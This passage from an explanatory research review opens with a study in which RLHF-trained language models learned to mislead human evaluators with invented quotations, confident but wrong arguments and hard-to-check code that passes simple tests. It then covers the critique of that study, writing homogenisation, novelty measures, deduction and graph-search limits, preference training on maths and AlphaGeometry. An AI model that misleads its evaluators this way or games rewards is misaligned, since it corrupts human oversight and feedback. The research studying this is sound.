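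They used two reward models for QuALITY, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about the same passages and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests.

Real accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings, but approval rose in all of them.

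| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The wrong answers had become harder to catch, even though evaluators tried no less hard on the later answers and, in programming, spent slightly longer on them. Asked about the effects of open-access publishing, one trained model supported the wrong choice with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Programs written by trained models were less readable, with fewer helper functions and more complex logic, and wrong ones could still pass every test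 an evaluator wrote.

Wen and colleagues call the effect unintended because the developers did not design the prompts, training data or reward to produce deception. Earlier studies had mostly induced deception on purpose, for example by training a model to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared. A probe that detected deception induced this way almost perfectly did little better than chance on the models from the new study.

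The paper acknowledges that it covers only two kinds of task, evaluators of similar skill, and yes-or-no judgments. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) raises a more serious objection. It reports that, in the original code, the model was given only the first few hundred tokens of each QuALITY story, and the reward model was given none of it. In about 86–88% of cases, according to GPT-4o, the excerpt was not enough to determine the right answer. Training could therefore hardly teach the model to answer correctly, though it could still teach it to sound convincing.

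Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original pattern with the general reward, which went up while accuracy fell slightly. They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They blame the original reward hacking entirely on the missing text, but their results don't quite show that. When they removed the text but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the reward hacking did not return, so the model or the prompting must also have mattered.

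The original authors replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that many companies also cut off long inputs to save computing power, and that a reward model that isn't given the story imitates raters who have no time to check a long text. They stood by the word "unintended", but added that "intentionality is a spectrum".

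The reply makes the set-up easier to understand, but the paper had not mentioned these important conditions. The QuALITY results are good evidence of what happens when neither the model nor its reward can check the facts, but they don't tell us much about RLHF in general. The programming result is less in doubt, because the critics did not rerun it. They did find that about a third of the problems were cut short, and that a 384-token limit on each program may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has repeated the human part of the study. The critics accept the underlying risk, and say that training on users' feedback has already made deployed systems more misleading.

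### Do people who write with the same model write the same thing?

Feedback training can also affect people when nothing in the output is false. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 writers to produce 300 short essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote three essays in random order, one alone, one with GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. When working with a model, the writer could press the tab key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them.

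Writers used both models about equally. They accepted roughly 70% of the requests' suggestions, and the models wrote about a third of the text. The main measure was homogenisation, which for each essay is its average similarity to the other essays on the same topic:

hom(d | t) = (1 / (|Dₜ| − 1)) Σ sim(d, d′), summed over every other essay d′ in Dₜ, the set of essays on topic t.

Padmakumar and He applied it to the full essays and to lists of their key points. They also measured what share of each group's phrases and key points were distinct.

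| Measure | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation of key points | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Distinct five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Distinct key points (one typical threshold) | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |

InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike, while GPT-3 had no significant effect. The change was small, about 8% on the first measure, but it affected the arguments as well as the wording. InstructGPT's five suggestions resembled one another more than GPT-3's did. The added similarity came from the model's text, and the parts people wrote themselves were as varied as before, which is somewhat reassuring. But one session can't show how writing with a model every day affects people. OpenAI also released the two models more than two years apart, so feedback training may not be the only difference that matters.

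Random words are varied, but they make bad text. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures novelty by combining originality and quality. Originality, o, is the share of short word sequences in an output that never appear in the model's training data. Quality, q, is a score from GPT-4o, rescaled from 0 to 1. Novelty is their harmonic mean, 2oq/(o + q), which is low if either is low. For example, nonsense with o = 0.9 and q = 0.1 scores 0.18.

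The team tested OLMo and Pythia, two families of models with public training data, on finishing stories, writing lines of poetry and solving practical problems with everyday objects. The best model without instruction training scored 8% below the human-written examples on stories, 30% below on poetry and 39% below on the practical problems. Larger models did better, mostly because quality improved. Asking for novelty or making the model's word choices more random tended to raise originality but lower quality.

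Instruction and preference training raised both quality and originality. On poetry, OLMo's quality score rose from 0.39 to 0.62, and the share of unseen five-word sequences rose from 41% to 71%. This is compatible with the InstructGPT result, because originality here means distance from the training data, while the essay study compared writers with one another. A model could do well on the first measure and badly on the second by giving every user the same new phrase. The team could compare only one pair of models, and their measure counts an old idea in new words as original. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), which cites the study, argues for looking beyond such word sequences when judging creativity.

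## Can language models reason beyond the examples they were trained on?

A model may answer a logic question correctly by reasoning or by recalling the answer from its training data. These are hard to tell apart when the question uses real-world facts, so Saparov and He He built tests from made-up facts.

### Deduction with invented facts

In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a generator of short deduction problems. A simplified version of one of their examples uses real animals:

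> All cats are carnivores. No carnivore is herbivorous. All carnivores are mammals. Fae is a cat. True or false: Fae is not herbivorous.

The proof takes two steps. Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore, and therefore Fae is not herbivorous. But a model could also answer from what it has read about cats. If the generator replaces "cat" and the names of the other animal groups with invented words such as "wumpus", the model must use the sentences in the problem.

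Every proof applies a single rule over and over (if all A are B, and x is an A, then x is a B), and the sentences follow a simple grammar. Saparov and He could therefore translate a model's chain of thought back into formal logic and check each step, not just the final answer. In September 2022 they tested several versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT on proofs of one, three and five steps, with 400 problems per condition.

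Only the strongest InstructGPT model did better than chance. It did well on proofs with one or three steps. On five-step proofs about invented things, its accuracy fell to chance when the problem listed the facts in the opposite order from the proof. When the facts were true in the real world, accuracy did not drop between three steps and five, because the model could use knowledge from its training to skip some steps.

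In the five-step problems with invented facts, about 93% of the model's individual steps followed strictly from what came before. The most common first mistake was a valid step in a useless direction, such as going from "Fae is a carnivore" to "Fae is a mammal". The longer the model stayed off the right path, the less likely it was to return. Showing it examples of a search that recovers from wrong turns did not change this. In a 2023 follow-up, Saparov, Pang, Padmakumar, Joshi and others found that accuracy falls as the correct proof gets longer.

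In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) also used invented facts to show a weakness in how models reason about causes. They finetuned Llama 2 models on statements about numbered events, such as "event1 preceded event2", then asked which events caused which. When the earlier event always came first in the training sentences, the smallest model learned only the order of the words. It picked the earlier event as the cause 93% of the time if the test wording kept that order, and 2% of the time if the wording reversed it.

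Reversing the order in 10% of the training sentences greatly reduced the problem. The models then made a more human mistake, inferring that one event caused another because it happened first. Larger models did this more often. Finetuning on explicit statements about which events did and did not cause others taught the model not to assume this. But the model did no better than guessing when it had to infer a cause from statements such as "if X had not happened, Y would not have happened", and making it ten times larger did not help.

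### Teaching a transformer to search

InstructGPT's wrong turns could have come from too little suitable training data, too small a model, or a limit of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. To tell these explanations apart, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. Their co-authors included Joshi, Pang, Padmakumar and He He.

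The task is to find a route through a set of points joined by arrows, and the model has to name the next point on the route. Suppose the arrows are 1→2, 2→3, 1→4, 4→5 and 6→4, and the model must get from 1 to 5. It can go to 2 or 4, but 2 leads only to 3, so the answer is 4.

This is also a proof problem. Let 1 stand for "Alice is a mammal", 2 for "Alice has fur", 3 for "Alice sheds", 4 for "Alice is warm-blooded" and 5 for "Alice can shiver". To prove that Alice can shiver, the model should first conclude that she is warm-blooded. It could also correctly conclude that she has fur, but that wouldn't help.

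The team measured difficulty by lookahead, which is how many steps the model must search before it can tell the right move from the wrong ones:

L = min(|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|)

Here |P| is the length of the path to the goal, and each |Sᵢ| is the length of a path that shares only the start with P. In the example both paths have two arrows, so L = 2. If only one arrow leaves the start, the next move is obvious however far away the goal is.

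The team used a program to generate as many training examples as they wanted, so a lack of data could not explain a failure. The model's performance still depended heavily on the kind of examples. When the program placed arrows at random, nearly all the problems had a lookahead of 1 or 2, and a model trained on them did badly even at a lookahead of 5, which it had occasionally seen in training. The team then designed a set in which all lookaheads were equally common and shortcuts did not work. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these examples was almost perfect on every kind of graph they tested, up to 41 points.

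A model trained on balanced problems with lookaheads up to 12 could also solve problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but none higher.

To find out how the trained model solved the problems, the team altered its attention weights one at a time. These weights control how information moves between positions in the input, and the team recorded which ones affected the answer. They then changed parts of the input to see what information each of those weights depended on. From this they reconstructed a procedure they call path merging.

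For each point, the model stores a set of points that can be reached from it. Each layer combines sets that overlap. In the example, the set for 1 first contains 2 and 4, while the set for 4 contains 5. Merging them shows that 5 can be reached from 1. The model does this for all points at once, and because each merge joins two stretches of path, the distance covered can double with every layer. The team found this procedure in almost all of the 2,000 problems they analysed, but not in an untrained network. The trained model often merged smaller sets than it could have, which helps explain why it did not generalise far beyond a lookahead of 12.

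So a transformer can learn a real search procedure, but learning it became much harder as the graphs grew. The team trained 14 copies of an eight-layer model at each of several graph sizes, giving each copy different random starting values. The share that learned the task fell almost to zero as graph size increased. When the team fixed the graph size at 31 points and made the models larger, the larger models improved faster at first but took no less training to solve the task fully.

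The task became easier when Saparov and colleagues let the model write out its search one step at a time, and three layers were enough for every size they tried. But these models also struggled as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but used more computing power overall. The researchers concluded that standard training would not teach future transformers to search robustly, though they allowed that much larger models might behave differently. They suggested curriculum learning, which starts with easy problems and gradually makes them harder.

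### Where reasoning models broke down

By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which write long chains of thought before answering. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96% and 99% on the hard part of NLGraph, an older graph benchmark. After moving to Purdue, Saparov worked with Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) on *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, which showed that NLGraph's hard graphs are easier than they look because, although they have many points, their average lookahead is below about 1.8.

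The team built a test, DeepRD, with 2,220 problems and lookaheads of up to 800. Each problem came both as a list of arrows and as a proof in ordinary sentences. With arrows, the models had to give the whole path, and their accuracy collapsed at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, or sooner when there were more branches. With sentences, they only had to give the next step, but their accuracy collapsed at around 16 to 32. When there were two possible next steps, it settled near 50%, the same as guessing. The full o3 model, which the team could afford to test only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, found 10% of the paths when there were two branches and none when there were more.

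Shojaee and colleagues (2025) had reported a similar collapse on puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*, and noticed that models wrote less as they approached it. Lawsen objected that some of those puzzles need so many moves that a model could run out of room to write them down. In DeepRD, the work grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, and R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their length limits. Both models also tended to write less on the harder problems.

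The collapse may have more to do with keeping track of a long list than with planning. The models also failed on long chains with no branches, where there was nothing to search. When the team listed the arrows of those chains in order, every model was nearly perfect. The team also read R1's reasoning in 20 cases where it had wrongly reported that there was no path. In 15 of them, R1 had missed an arrow in the prompt, and it then often continued sensibly down the wrong branch.

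Rameshkumar and colleagues also asked how often such hard problems occur in practice. In one large knowledge graph, the 99th percentile for lookahead was 100, so the models could have handled most questions about it. Mathematical proofs looked harder. Half the proofs in the NaturalProofs collection were longer than about 16 lines, and the models became much worse at finding planted errors as proofs got longer. But the collection contains mistakes, and the number of lines is a rough measure of lookahead because a long proof can consist of easy steps.

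Models had trouble with explanation as well as deduction. In a study by Yunxin Sun, another DeepRD author, models could explain observations in simple made-up worlds but struggled in complex ones, and they often failed to find the simplest correct explanation.

### Training on right and wrong solutions

While Saparov studied these limits, Pang worked on ways to make models reason better. Pang, Yuan and colleagues, including He He, described one in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). It needs questions with known answers, but no human ratings of the reasoning.

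The team started with Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model and about 7,500 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem. The team sorted these by whether the final answer was right, paired right solutions with wrong ones, and trained the model on around 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The improved model then wrote new solutions for the next round, and the team ran four rounds in all.

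For a right solution w and a wrong solution l to the same problem, the training loss is:

loss = −log σ( β log[M(w)/Mₜ(w)] − β log[M(l)/Mₜ(l)] ) − α log M(w) / |w|

M(w) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole correct solution, and Mₜ(w) is the probability from the model at the start of the round. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and |w| is the solution's length. The team set β to 0.1 and α to 1 for the maths problems.

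The σ term comes from an existing method, direct preference optimization (DPO), and pushes the model to favour the right solution over the wrong one more strongly than before. But it depends only on the gap between them, so the loss can fall even while the right solution becomes less likely, as long as the wrong one's probability drops faster. The team saw this happen. The likelihood term at the end of the formula prevents it by rewarding the model for giving the right solution a high probability.

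Training on right solutions alone had a different problem. Wrong solutions became more likely too, presumably because the two kinds look so similar.

| Training of Llama 2 70B chat | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6% |
| Solutions written by people | 63.5% |
| The model's own right solutions | 65.2% |
| Pairs, DPO only | 61.8% |
| Pairs, DPO and likelihood term, one round | 73.1% |
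| The same, four rounds | 81.6% |

Doubling the number of pairs in a single round gave only 74.8%, while a second round gave 78.0%, so having the improved model write new solutions helped. The fourth round added half a point. Accuracy also rose from 77.8% to 86.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. These scores are now dated, and GPT-4 had already reached 92.0% on GSM8K at the time.

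Pang lists Meta's Llama 3 and ESM3, a model of proteins, as notable uses of the method. The experiments don't show that it helps models reason about unfamiliar kinds of problems, though, because the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions. The method also counts a solution as right if the final answer is right, even if the reasoning is bad, which leaves some room for reward hacking.

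Trieu Trinh, another of He He's PhD students, combined a language model with a program that follows strict logical rules, an approach that Saparov and He had suggested might help with proof planning. Trinh, Wu and He (2024) described the system, AlphaGeometry, in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. The program derives everything it can from a diagram, and if that doesn't produce a proof, the language model adds a point or line. Few human proofs are in a form that a computer can check, so the team trained the model on millions of computer-generated examples. According to Scientific American's *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians*, AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past olympiad problems, about as many as a human gold medallist would, and found a more general solution to a problem from 2004. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gold-medalist Performance in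 Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that its successor did better than an average gold medallist.

### After the proofs of 2026

Rameshkumar and colleagues argued that reasoning models were unlikely to succeed at automated research if they could not generalise to more complex problems. In 2026, AI systems solved long-open problems in mathematics. Nobody had written those proofs before, so the systems could not have recalled them. The failures of InstructGPT in 2022 and o3 in 2025 are a poor guide to what AI can now prove.

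The DeepRD results can still be correct. Following 300 arrows through a shuffled list without a mistake is very different from proving a theorem, where a system can write down intermediate results, abandon a bad idea and check its work. A short computer program would solve the arrow problems immediately, but DeepRD measured how reliably certain models solved them unaided, and newer models may well do better.

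The new results cast less doubt on the search study, because most of its experiments test what a transformer can work out before it writes anything. That ability still matters when a model reasons at length, since looking further ahead should help it take fewer wrong steps. On his Purdue project page, *Reasoning Capabilities and Limitations of Large-scale Natural Language Understanding Models*, Saparov asks whether such limits are inherent in the architecture or whether different training could overcome them.

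His group gave a partial answer in October 2026. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) tried the gradual training that the search study had suggested. They finetuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained model, on proof problems with lookaheads up to 8, and raised the maximum by 8 each time the model reached 98% accuracy. The model reached 98% on problems with lookaheads up to 256, without writing any intermediate steps. The same model trained on the full range of difficulty from the start, with the same amount of computing, stalled at about 45%.

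Size now helped as well, contrary to the earlier finding. Given equal computing power, three models from the Pythia family with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters reached lookaheads of 44, 58 and 94. But progress slowed as training went on, and the team fitted a curve with a ceiling to it:

L = Lₘₐₓ (1 − exp(−(C/C₀)ᵏ))

C is the computing power used so far, Lₘₐₓ is the ceiling, and C₀ and k set the shape of the curve. The estimated ceilings for the three models were 51, 82 and 235. The estimate of 82 is fairly convincing, because that model reached 75 and its last five steps took about 42% of its computing budget. The largest model only reached 133, so its ceiling of 235 is much more of an extrapolation. Size isn't the only factor, since the much smaller Qwen model had an estimated ceiling of 324. A different curriculum might also change these ceilings.

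The training carried over to some problems in ordinary language. A larger Qwen model trained with the curriculum beat one trained without it on 11 of 14 reasoning benchmarks. On one version of ProofWriter, a test of multi-step deduction, it scored 54.9%, compared with 40.6% for the model trained without the curriculum. Each result comes from a single training run, and some of the differences are small. Huang and colleagues plan to train these models with reinforcement learning to test whether looking further ahead leads to shorter chains of thought with less backtracking.
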